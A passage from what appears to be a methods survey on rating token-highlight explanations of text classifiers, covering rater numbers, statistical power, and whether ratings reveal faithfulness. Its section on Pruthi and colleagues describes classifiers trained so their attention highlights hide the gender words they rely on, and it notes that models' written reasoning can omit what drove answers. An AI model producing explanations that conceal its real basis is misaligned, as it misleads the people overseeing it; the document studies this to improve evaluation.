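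It also helps to ask raters for a short reason when their scores for a highlight are far apart. The reason can reveal an error, such as "I didn't see the word 'not'", or an argument that other raters might accept, such as "The joke depends on 'sandwiches'".

### Preserving differences in the data

If disagreement persists through these checks, researchers should report scores separately for each group. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but does not reconcile two opposing standards.

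Combining human markings requires similar care. Suppose three people mark the Odeon review. The first marks "wonderful" and "happy", the second "acting is wonderful", and the third "left happy". A majority vote keeps only "wonderful" and "happy". The union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, adds "acting", "is" and "left". A third option is to score each word by the share of people who marked it, so "wonderful" and "happy" get 0.67 and the other three get 0.33. This keeps the minority's choices but gives them less weight than the majority's.

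Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to match either majority markings or averaged markings. For one type of classifier, averages gave slightly better agreement with human markings on HateXplain, with a token F1 of 0.68 against 0.65. On HateBRXplain, where the annotators agreed more, majority markings did better, at 0.75 against 0.66. This would be expected if averages help mainly when people disagree, but each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance.

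## How many texts and raters a study needs

If raters score integrated gradients 0.3 points above LIME, the gap may come from the particular texts they saw, the particular people who took part, or the training run that produced the classifier. A study samples texts, raters and training runs, and having many of one does not make up for having few of another.

| What the study samples | If there are too few, the result may not hold for |
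|---|---|
| Texts | Other texts of the same kind |
| Raters | Other people |
| Trained copies of the classifier | The same classifier trained again |

A study with 1,000 film reviews, three raters and one trained classifier supports conclusions about other film reviews, but not about other raters or other classifiers.

### Why 200 ratings are worth fewer than 200

Suppose five raters score one highlight for each of 40 texts. The five scores for a text tend to be similar, because an excellent or useless highlight affects all five raters. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same text, and m is the number of ratings per text, then

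design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 200 ratings estimate the average score as precisely as 200/2.2, or about 91, independent ratings would. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error is ±0.25 points. Treating the 200 ratings as independent would understate it as ±0.17. Adding raters for the same 40 texts could never give more precision than 40/0.3, or about 133, independent ratings.

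This calculation is a simplification. It assumes that ratings of different texts are unrelated, as if five new people rated each text. Usually the same people rate many texts, and a lenient rater is lenient on all of them. Suppose differences between texts account for 30% of the variance in ratings, differences in leniency for 20%, and everything else for 50%. If the same five people rate all 40 texts, the variance of the average, as a share of the variance of one rating, is

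0.3/40 + 0.2/5 + 0.5/200 = 0.05

An average of only 20 independent ratings would have the same variance. Doubling the number of texts raises that number to 22, and doubling the number of raters raises it to 35.

A model with crossed random effects, such as the ordinal model described earlier, estimates these shares. The effects are crossed because each rater scores many texts and each text has many raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) used such a model for dialogue ratings, with about five annotators per dialogue.

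### Comparing two methods

Leniency cancels out when every rater scores highlights from both methods. But raters also differ in how much they prefer one method to the other, and the preference varies from text to text. If K raters each score both methods' highlights for N texts, the variance of the average difference is

σ²(raters)/K + σ²(texts)/N + 2σ²(residual)/(N · K)

where the first two terms describe how much the preference varies between raters and between texts. Adding texts does nothing to the first term.

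In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated these quantities from several large collections of human ratings, mostly of generated text, to find the power of typical studies. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The table applies the formula to their "high variance" estimates, which were typical of most of the collections. It gives the smallest true difference, in points on a 1-to-5 scale, that a study would detect with 80% power.

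| Raters | Texts | Ratings per method | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.44 |

With three raters, using five times as many texts hardly helps. The true figures for three raters are probably worse, because the calculation assumes the researchers know how much raters differ, and three raters give only a rough estimate of that.

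Card and colleagues' own simulations agree with the first row. They found that three raters and 100 texts were too few unless the difference was at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That design was also the most common in their survey of 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In that survey, 69% of the experiments used 100 texts or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per text. Raters in these studies did not judge highlights, so a researcher planning a highlighting study should replace the estimates with ones from a pilot.

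### Resampling texts and raters

A bootstrap gives a margin of error without a formula for the variance. For the study with 40 texts and five raters, the researcher draws 40 texts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She then draws five raters in the same way, keeps the ratings those raters gave those texts, and calculates the difference between the methods. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

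The researcher has to draw whole raters, with all their ratings, rather than new raters for each text. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared the two methods using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched the human answers and a worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the lowest p-value for accuracy was 0.045 with whole raters and 0.019 with raters drawn separately for each conversation. Drawing raters separately ignores that the same people rate many texts, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

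Resampling can't make up for having too few raters. Drawing five raters from five with replacement gives only 126 different combinations, all drawn from the same five people's ratings.

### What more raters add

Extra raters also make the scores of individual highlights more dependable. The reliability of an average over k raters is the correlation to expect between it and the average of another k raters for the same highlights. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts it from ρ, the reliability of a single rater:

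reliability of the average = k · ρ / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

| Raters per text | Reliability if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

The step from one rater to five adds 0.38, while the step from ten to twenty adds only 0.09.

The formula can be accurate for real ratings. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent word meanings, averages over four raters correlated at 0.73 with averages over four other raters. From this figure, the formula predicts that the correlation with the other four would be 0.65 for averages over two raters and 0.70 for averages over three. The study found these same values.

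Researchers can also solve the formula for k, the number of raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, sets a target reliability of 0.75, which requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. With ρ = 0.3, a study needs seven raters.

Reliability matters most when a study relates the scores of individual highlights to another measure, such as deletion comprehensiveness. Unreliable ratings weaken the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27 with one rater per highlight and 0.45 with ten.

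The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between texts and raters depends on the result a study reports. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models against human labels from five datasets. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the findings. More texts generally help if the study measures agreement with the majority label, while more raters per text, often over ten, are needed if it compares the whole range of opinions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that even five to ten raters per text were too few for many common measures.

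Their exact numbers may not apply to highlights, but the distinction does. A researcher who wants to show that people disagree about the highlight on the Boy Scouts post needs many ratings of that one highlight. A researcher who wants an average reasonableness score for highlights on film reviews needs many reviews, and enough raters that one strict rater can't shift the average much.

### More than one trained classifier

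The retrained news classifiers described earlier often differed in which words mattered, and other classifiers vary in the same way. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their last layers. For texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction, the researchers compared the top quarter of tokens in each explanation. The average intersection-over-union ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, depending on the dataset, the model and the explanation method.

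These models were from 2018 and 2019, but later work with similar models found the same problem. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained 200 copies of a French news classifier and selected the 100 most accurate, which did not differ significantly in accuracy. The correlation between the copies' token scores was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for another.

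Explanations vary less between copies of a classifier when the task is simple. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained copies to tell sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James", and the copies' explanations were almost the same. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the explanations for that class varied much more.

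To cover several training runs, researchers could train five copies of the classifier and use each for a random fifth of the texts. Both methods would explain the same copy on any given text. This takes more computing time but no extra ratings.

### How many choices a comparison needs

Power is easier to calculate for pairwise choices. Suppose raters would choose highlights from integrated gradients over those from LIME 60% of the time, leaving out ties. To detect this with 80% power at the 5% level, a study needs about

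n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

independent choices. This is an approximation, and an exact sign test needs a few more. The number rises steeply as the preference gets weaker.

| True preference, without ties | Choices needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 783 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 65 to 35 | 85 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 75 to 25 | 29 |

Ties increase the total needed. In Strout and colleagues' comparison of two networks, 36% of the reviews ended in a tie. At that rate, a study would need about 304 texts to get 194 untied results. If several raters judge the same text, the study must also multiply the total by the design effect, unless it uses one majority verdict per text.

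With 40 untied choices between two methods, one method must win at least 27 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A method that raters truly prefer 60% of the time would win 24 on average, and would win 27 or more in only 21% of such studies.

### Why small studies exaggerate

The 21% of studies with a significant result would also overstate the better method's lead. With 40 choices, the better method must win at least 27, or 67.5%, to be significantly ahead, so every significant result in its favour is well above its true share of 60%. These results average about 71%, which is a lead of 42 percentage points instead of the true 20. With 194 choices, the average significant result is about 61%.

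Card and colleagues call this exaggeration a Type-M (magnitude) error. Small studies also make Type-S errors more likely, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. In their example, where the true preference is 65%, a comparison with 100 people has over 80% power. With 25 people, power drops to about 30%, and significant results exaggerate the preference much more.

The problem gets worse if journals and conferences mostly accept significant results. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 2019 survey and found that differences between systems were slightly larger in studies with fewer texts, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.32).

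A significant result therefore doesn't prove that a study was large enough. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference doesn't help either. Card and colleagues point out that this figure is just the p-value in another form.

### Many ratings from eight people

For a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) collected 9,600 ratings from eight participants. Each participant judged 100 hate speech classifications under four conditions, scoring plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. One condition showed only the output of a BERT classifier. The other three added explanations written by GPT, so the study was mostly about free text rather than highlights. GPT's input differed across these three: one left out BERT's label, one included it, and one included both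 the label and SHAP scores for the tokens.

Participants rated all three kinds of GPT explanation 0.48 to 0.67 standard deviations above the bare BERT output on every scale (p < 0.001). Trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96 to 98% of those for correct ones. Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points.

Aziz also compared the faithfulness ratings with a "ground truth" based on the words that people had marked in HateXplain, and found correlations below 0.03. Explanations that agreed more with the marked words did not get noticeably higher ratings, but this doesn't directly test whether participants could recognise a faithful explanation.

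The 100 texts give a reasonable basis for conclusions about similar posts, but every conclusion about people depends on eight participants, who gave 1,200 ratings each. The preference for GPT explanations could still be reliable. If all eight participants shared it, a sign test with one result per person would give p = 0.008. The thesis would be more convincing if it reported a separate average for each participant.

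The improvement from SHAP is much less certain. With eight raters and 100 texts, Card and colleagues' high-variance estimates imply a standard error of about 0.17 points for the difference between two conditions, which is as large as the improvement. Their low-variance estimates imply about 0.08, which would make the improvement borderline significant. Adding texts would barely reduce the standard error, but thirty raters with 27 texts each would have given better evidence with about the same number of ratings.

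The trust finding also needs care. If the average trust rating for correct classifications was 4, 96% of that is 3.84, a fall of 0.16 points. The fall is almost the same size as the SHAP improvement, yet the thesis treats the improvement as a real effect and the fall as barely any change.

Some studies have the opposite balance of texts to raters. *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025), a thesis at Radboud University, had 211 participants judge highlights made by people or by a language model for tweets about disasters. Different participants saw different kinds of highlight, so differences in how leniently they rated did not cancel out when the kinds were compared. With two equal groups, a study of this size has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations.

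### Planning a study

A pilot with perhaps ten raters and 20 texts can show how much raters and texts vary, how often choices end in ties, and which instructions people misunderstand. It is too small to show how large the difference between the methods is, so researchers should plan the main study to detect the smallest difference that would matter to them, such as 0.3 points.

Card and colleagues recommend simulation for designs with no simple formula for power. The researcher writes a program that generates artificial ratings with the assumed difference and the variation from the pilot, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power. Because the assumptions are uncertain, trying several values for each is worthwhile.

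Before collecting the main data, researchers should write down the main comparison, the question it uses, the number of texts and raters, and the rules for excluding people and answers. Otherwise they can be tempted to drop a careless rater only when that rater prefers the method they don't favor. They should also decide in advance when to stop collecting ratings. Someone who checks the p-value after every ten raters and stops once it falls below 0.05 will eventually find a significant difference between two identical methods.

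If a classifier is 94% accurate, a random sample of 100 texts would include about six wrong predictions. To study how people rate highlights for wrong labels, researchers should deliberately select more of these texts, for example 50 with correct labels and 50 with wrong ones. They then need to weight the overall average by the classifier's accuracy. If highlights average 4.0 for correct labels and 2.5 for wrong ones, the plain average is 3.25, but the average for the classifier's normal output is 0.94 · 4.0 + 0.06 · 2.5 = 3.91.

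Comparing three explanation methods in pairs on three questions takes nine tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 37%. Dividing the 5% level by nine keeps this chance below 5%, but detecting a 60 to 40 preference then takes about 324 choices instead of 194. Researchers can instead name the most important comparison in advance, test it at the 5% level, and treat the others as exploratory.

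Studies should report confidence intervals as well as p-values. If one method wins 24 of 40 choices, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 45% to 74%, so raters could slightly prefer the other method or strongly prefer this one. With 116 wins out of 194, almost the same share, the interval is 53% to 66%. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting studies of this kind, has fields for the number and type of raters and for the power calculation with its script. Publishing the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater, would let other researchers estimate how much ratings vary when they plan their own studies.

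## Whether ratings reveal how the classifier decided

Good ratings can be used to argue that a highlight shows the evidence the classifier used. The argument is that raters find the highlight reasonable and complete, and a classifier that labels texts accurately must be using reasonable evidence.

Highlight A of the Odeon review illustrates how a highlight could get high ratings without revealing how the classifier decided. Raters could well score "wonderful" and "happy" high for both reasonableness and coverage, and the classifier gets the label right, but the invented deletion results suggest that "Odeon" mattered most.

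The argument wrongly assumes that an accurate classifier must use reasonable evidence. If the name of a cinema, such as the Odeon, appears mostly in positive reviews, it helps a classifier label reviews correctly, including new ones from the same source. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, which gave weight to the header word "Posting", was also accurate on new texts. Such a classifier fails only when the word appears with a different label, for example when a negative review mentions the Odeon.

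Ratings would not reveal how a classifier decided even if it used only reasonable evidence, because a text often contains several pieces of reasonable evidence. The classifier might rely on "wonderful" while the highlight marks "happy".

A high rating is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful highlights receive high ratings more often than unfaithful ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

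odds of faithfulness after a high rating = odds before · P(high rating if faithful) / P(high rating if unfaithful)

The table applies the rule to three invented cases, each starting from even odds.

| Case | Faithful highlights rated highly | Unfaithful highlights rated highly | Odds after a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses sensible words, and the method's mistakes are random words | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
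| The classifier uses sensible words, and the method's mistakes also look sensible | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| The classifier uses a shortcut, and the method's mistakes look sensible | 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 |

The same high rating can therefore count for faithfulness, against it, or neither. To know which, a researcher would already need to know what kind of evidence the classifier uses and what kind of mistakes the highlighting method makes.

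Raters usually like human rationales, which are highlights marked by people who knew nothing about how the classifier worked, so a high rating does not show that a highlight reflects how the classifier decided. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when language models explain human decisions, judgements of plausibility show only that a model can produce plausible reasons. To support a stronger claim, the evidence must rule out a system that merely invents good reasons for a known outcome. A highlighting study could include such a system as a control, for example a program that looks up the predicted label and marks words from a list of positive or negative terms. If its highlights score as well as those from integrated gradients, the ratings give no reason to think that integrated gradients is faithful.

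### Asking raters about faithfulness

Some researchers, including Muscato and colleagues, have asked raters directly whether the highlighted words influenced the classifier, but raters still cannot see the classifier's computation.

Suppose two classifiers both label the Odeon review positive with probability 0.94. One relies on "wonderful" and "happy", and the other on "Odeon". If an explanation method produces highlight A for both, raters see the same page and have no basis for giving different scores, even though highlight A is faithful to only one of the classifiers.

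Asking people directly can still show what they believe about a classifier. Those beliefs matter because someone who thinks a classifier ignores gender or nationality may approve its use. The scores measure perceived faithfulness, and researchers should call them that.

### Hiding the evidence from raters

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately built classifiers whose highlights concealed the words the classifiers used. One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened the link between gender and occupation by removing nine tenths of the female surgeons and nine tenths of the male non-surgeons, which encouraged classifiers to use words such as "she" and "Mr".

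The highlights came from attention weights, which add up to 1 over the words of a text. During training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on gender words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.69 if gender words receive half the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The classifier can avoid the penalty and still use gender if the information reaches the output some other way.

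Penalising one type of network for attention on gender words cut that attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. When the researchers removed the gender words from the data, the same type of network reached only 93.3% accuracy. The penalised classifier could hardly have kept its accuracy without using those words.

Information about gender could still reach the output through the representations of neighbouring words. To test this, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in a classifier trained to identify a person's gender. It was still right more than 99% of the time, while a simpler network that does not mix information between words fell to about 50%. In the simpler network, the vectors for gender words had instead grown larger during training, which compensated for their small weights under the penalty.

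Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students who did not know about the research. The students judged 50 examples from each of three classifiers: an ordinary one, the penalised one, and one trained by an earlier method to make its attention as different as possible from the ordinary classifier's. For each example, they said whether they suspected gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they scored from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions.

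| Classifier | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average score for capturing the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention trained to be as different as possible | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attention penalised for gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three classifiers were about 96% accurate and used gender. The students distrusted the classifier with the most altered attention, probably because it usually highlighted a single uninformative word. The penalised classifier still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", and it scored 2.67, close to the ordinary classifier's 3.00. Each student gave only one score per classifier, so this difference amounts to one point from one student.

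The students agreed almost perfectly about the influence of gender, with a kappa of 0.97, but they had all seen the same misleading highlights. High agreement among raters therefore does not show that they are right about the classifier.

The study had three participants and one task, and the researchers had altered both the data and the training. Accuracy fell without gender words, so those words affected some predictions, but they may not have affected every prediction the students saw. The experiment also does not show how often an ordinary explanation method misleads people by accident. It does show that a classifier can satisfy raters while using evidence they would object to.

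Newer language models often explain their answers in writing, which raises the same problem. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), the reasoning a model writes before its answer can omit factors that strongly affected the answer. It also cites a 2025 finding by Levy and colleagues that readers fail to identify the causal relations in how a model produced this text. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

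An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, since it may accurately describe the bad reason behind that answer. So comparing persuasiveness with correctness is different from comparing it with faithfulness. These findings also concern written explanations, so they do not show how often token highlights from current models would mislead raters.

### Whether explanations help people predict the classifier

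If people learn something true about a classifier from a highlight, they should become better at predicting its output. A simulation test measures whether they do. In the forward version, people predict the classifier's output for new texts. In the counterfactual version, they see a text and the label the classifier gave it, then predict the classifier's label for an altered copy.

Simulation tests are easy to get wrong because highlighting the same text whose label people must predict can give away the answer. For example, a program that marks "wonderful" in the Odeon review whenever the classifier outputs positive, and "thin" whenever it outputs negative, would let people guess the label very accurately without showing them why the classifier chose it.

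Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped students predict a classifier's output. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for altered texts before and after seeing explanations of the originals. Hase and Bansal designed both tests so that any systematic gain between the two rounds should come from the explanations.

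The researchers also made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the original texts, so students who simply worked out the correct label of each text would match the classifier only half the time. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the prediction in half the cases.

In all, 32 students gave 2,166 responses about two classifiers, one for sentences from film reviews and one for tables of personal data used to predict income. They used five kinds of explanation:

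- LIME listed the most important words with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the prediction.
- The prototype method showed a similar training example and the words that made it similar.
- The decision boundary method changed the text step by step until the prediction changed.
- The composite combined the other four.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table gives the results for film reviews. Before seeing the explanations, students predicted the classifier's output correctly about 63% of the time.

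| Explanation | Average rating | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | ±9.6 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | ±11.1 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | ±9.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | ±9.4 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | ±13.3 |

No method produced a clear gain in accuracy on text. LIME had the highest rating but only the fourth-largest gain, though the margins of error are too wide to rank the methods by gain. On the tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.014), so the test could detect a large effect.

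An explanation can mark relevant words and still be of little use. In one case, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME had listed all three of the replaced words, but with weights too small for anyone to have expected the change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

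Hase and Bansal then compared students' ratings with their predictions in the counterfactual test. If high ratings identify helpful explanations, students should be right more often after seeing explanations they rated highly. From 640 responses about text, the researchers estimated that correctness changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points when the rating rose from 4 to 5.

This interval includes zero, but ratings and correctness could still be substantially linked. If the true figure were 5 percentage points for each step on the rating scale, students would be correct about 20 points more often after an explanation they rated 6 than after one they rated 2. The researchers say they have not shown that there is no association.

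The comparison also uses whether students predicted correctly after seeing the explanation, not whether they improved. Students may give high ratings to explanations of easy texts, where they would have predicted correctly anyway. A larger study could relate each rating to the change in correctness between the two rounds, which would distinguish helpful explanations from explanations of easy texts.

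### Why other studies seem more encouraging

In Nguyen's (2018) *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, crowd workers saw a film review or a newsgroup post with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. For film reviews, they were right 52% of the time with random words, 85% with LIME and 87% with words chosen by deleting one word at a time. Their average confidence rose only from 3.40 to 3.69 on a five-point scale, so it reflected the improvement much less clearly than their guesses did.

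Nguyen also deleted the ten most important words in order and measured the average fall in the classifier's probability. For wrongly classified texts, where workers could not guess the classifier's answer by naming the text's correct label, the correlation between this fall and the share of correct guesses reached 0.37. Most other correlations were weaker. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so workers tended to guess slightly worse when the highlighted words mattered more to the classifier.

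An email from the atheism newsgroup suggests why. The classifier labelled it Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "discussions". These words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and the deletion test confirmed that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Workers did not know about this pattern, so they read the email and wrongly guessed that the classifier had chosen atheism, even though the highlighting was accurate.

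The best evidence in Nguyen's study comes from replacing eight of the ten highlighted words with random words, which lowered correct guesses about reviews rightly labelled positive from 94% to 74%. Better highlights therefore helped workers guess. However, workers could see the highlights while guessing, so some of the help may have come from words that gave away the label. Nguyen also did not ask anyone how reasonable the highlights were. The moderate correlation is between a deletion test and a guessing test, so it provides little evidence about whether plausibility ratings measure faithfulness.

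In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) chose the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, for which people have few expectations about the right evidence. People are right about 60% of the time, while the study's BERT classifier was 89.8% accurate. The 173 crowd workers guessed the classifier's output for each review, then edited the review to lower its confidence without changing the opinion expressed. They saw the prediction change as they typed. Explanations appeared during 20 training reviews but not during 10 test reviews.

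The researchers compared LIME and integrated gradients with weights from a linear model they trained to imitate BERT. One group also saw the 20 words that this linear model associated most strongly with each label.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in BERT's confidence during the test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
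| Weights from the linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| Weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations clearly improved workers' guesses. Showing the linear model's weights together with the word lists did help them edit the test reviews, by an estimated 14.3 points over no explanation (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The weights alone gave a smaller and less certain advantage. Unlike a highlight, which shows what mattered in one text, the lists described patterns that workers could use in later texts.

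Workers also tried to guess the output of a simple linear classifier, with its actual word weights as the explanation. These weights are faithful by definition, yet they raised correct guesses only from 53.1% to 54.5%, which could easily be chance. A poor result in a simulation test therefore does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because people may be unable to remember or combine the weights. The scores in this study also include reviews from early in training, before workers had seen many explanations, which would make any learning harder to detect.

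Highlights can improve people's performance without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. Separating the explained texts from the test texts removes the most obvious form of this problem, but people may still learn a useful pattern other than the one the classifier uses.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by building a classifier that they know relies on particular evidence. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial shortcuts to training data.

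The researchers first copied some texts, inserted special tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the tokens, regardless of the original text. In the simplest version, one token always meant label 0 and another always meant label 1. In a harder version, the label depended on the order of the two tokens, so neither token alone indicated the label. They added the altered copies to the original data, making it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture.

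The researchers then checked that the classifiers used the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so no other words could have predicted the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. For texts with the shortcut, the researchers therefore knew which tokens a faithful highlight should mark.

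The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short sentences from film reviews. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
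| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient-times-input was excellent for the LSTM but poor for BERT. The size of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but missed about half of the tokens in ordered pairs for the LSTM. A gradient has many numbers for each token, and averaging them instead of measuring their overall size lowered BERT's result for a single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. The integrated gradients figures use a baseline of masked or unknown tokens, and other baselines often did worse for BERT.

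A method that passed with one classifier may therefore not be faithful to another. The planted-shortcut results support Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of text.

The test also has limits. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier once, and both types of network are old. Planted tokens are also unusually clear evidence because they completely determine the label. A method that finds them might miss a cinema name that only slightly favours the positive label, or a shortcut based on grammar or text length.

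The same procedure could show how well ratings track faithfulness. Researchers could plant an ordinary word instead of an artificial token, provided that no training text contradicts the pattern. For example, they could insert "Odeon" into copies of reviews and label every copy positive, then do the same with another cinema's name and negative labels. Raters who did not know about the shortcut would then score highlights from several methods. They should give low scores for reasonableness to methods that correctly marked "Odeon" and high scores to methods that marked "wonderful" instead. If so, choosing the highest-rated method would mean choosing one that missed the planted word.

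### What deletion tests add

Planting a shortcut requires training a new classifier, so the results are not direct evidence about a classifier already in use. Researchers can run deletion tests on the existing classifier, using the same highlights that raters saw.

Deletion tests can create strange texts and miss repeated evidence. They also rely on the assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that different parts of the text contribute independently. This assumption often fails. In "not happy", the effect of "happy" depends on "not", so the fall in probability after deleting one word cannot be attributed to that word alone.

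Large language models create further difficulties. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed, because it can use what it learned in training. An unchanged answer could mean that the explanation was wrong, or that the model reached the same answer by other means once the evidence was gone. A model may also refuse to answer a damaged text, react to a missing comma, or answer differently when it receives the same text twice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which studied generated text rather than classification, found that deletion scores had a ceiling because the models could produce plausible text from memory.

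Researchers can reduce some of these problems by running the model several times on the unchanged text to measure how much its answers vary. They can also delete an equal number of random words to measure how much of the change comes from damage to the text. If deleting the highlighted words changes the answers much more than rerunning the model or deleting random words does, the prediction probably depended on the highlighted words.

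No single test of faithfulness is decisive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Agreement among a deletion test, a planted-shortcut test and a simulation test is more convincing than a good result on one of them, since they have different weaknesses.

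### The case for ratings

Ratings are still useful when a highlight only has to help the reader. For example, a highlight that marks the abusive phrase in a long post helps a moderator find it, even if the classifier detected the abuse in some other way. Moderators' ratings are a suitable measure of this help, although it would be better to measure how long moderators take and how many mistakes they make.

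People also need to be able to read an explanation to use it. The legal expert who rejected most of the machine-selected passages from court decisions had found a real fault, regardless of how those passages affected the classifier, and deletion scores had not revealed it.

The most interesting defence of ratings is that they can expose a bad classifier. If a highlight is faithful but looks wrong, the classifier may be using a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues' "Posting" example and highlight B both illustrate this.

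*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested whether people can use highlights to tell which of two classifiers is worse. Participants saw the same text twice, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each classifier, and chose the classifier that seemed more reasonable. Both classifiers had predicted the same label. A confident correct choice scored 1, a confident wrong choice scored −1, and no preference scored 0.

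For Amazon product reviews, the best of seven explanation methods had an average score of 0.07, which was not significantly better than the 0.02 for random highlights. Participants did somewhat better with scientific abstracts. When both classifiers were right, two methods that highlighted phrases averaged 0.24 and 0.22, while random highlights scored below zero. No method did clearly better than the others when both classifiers were wrong.

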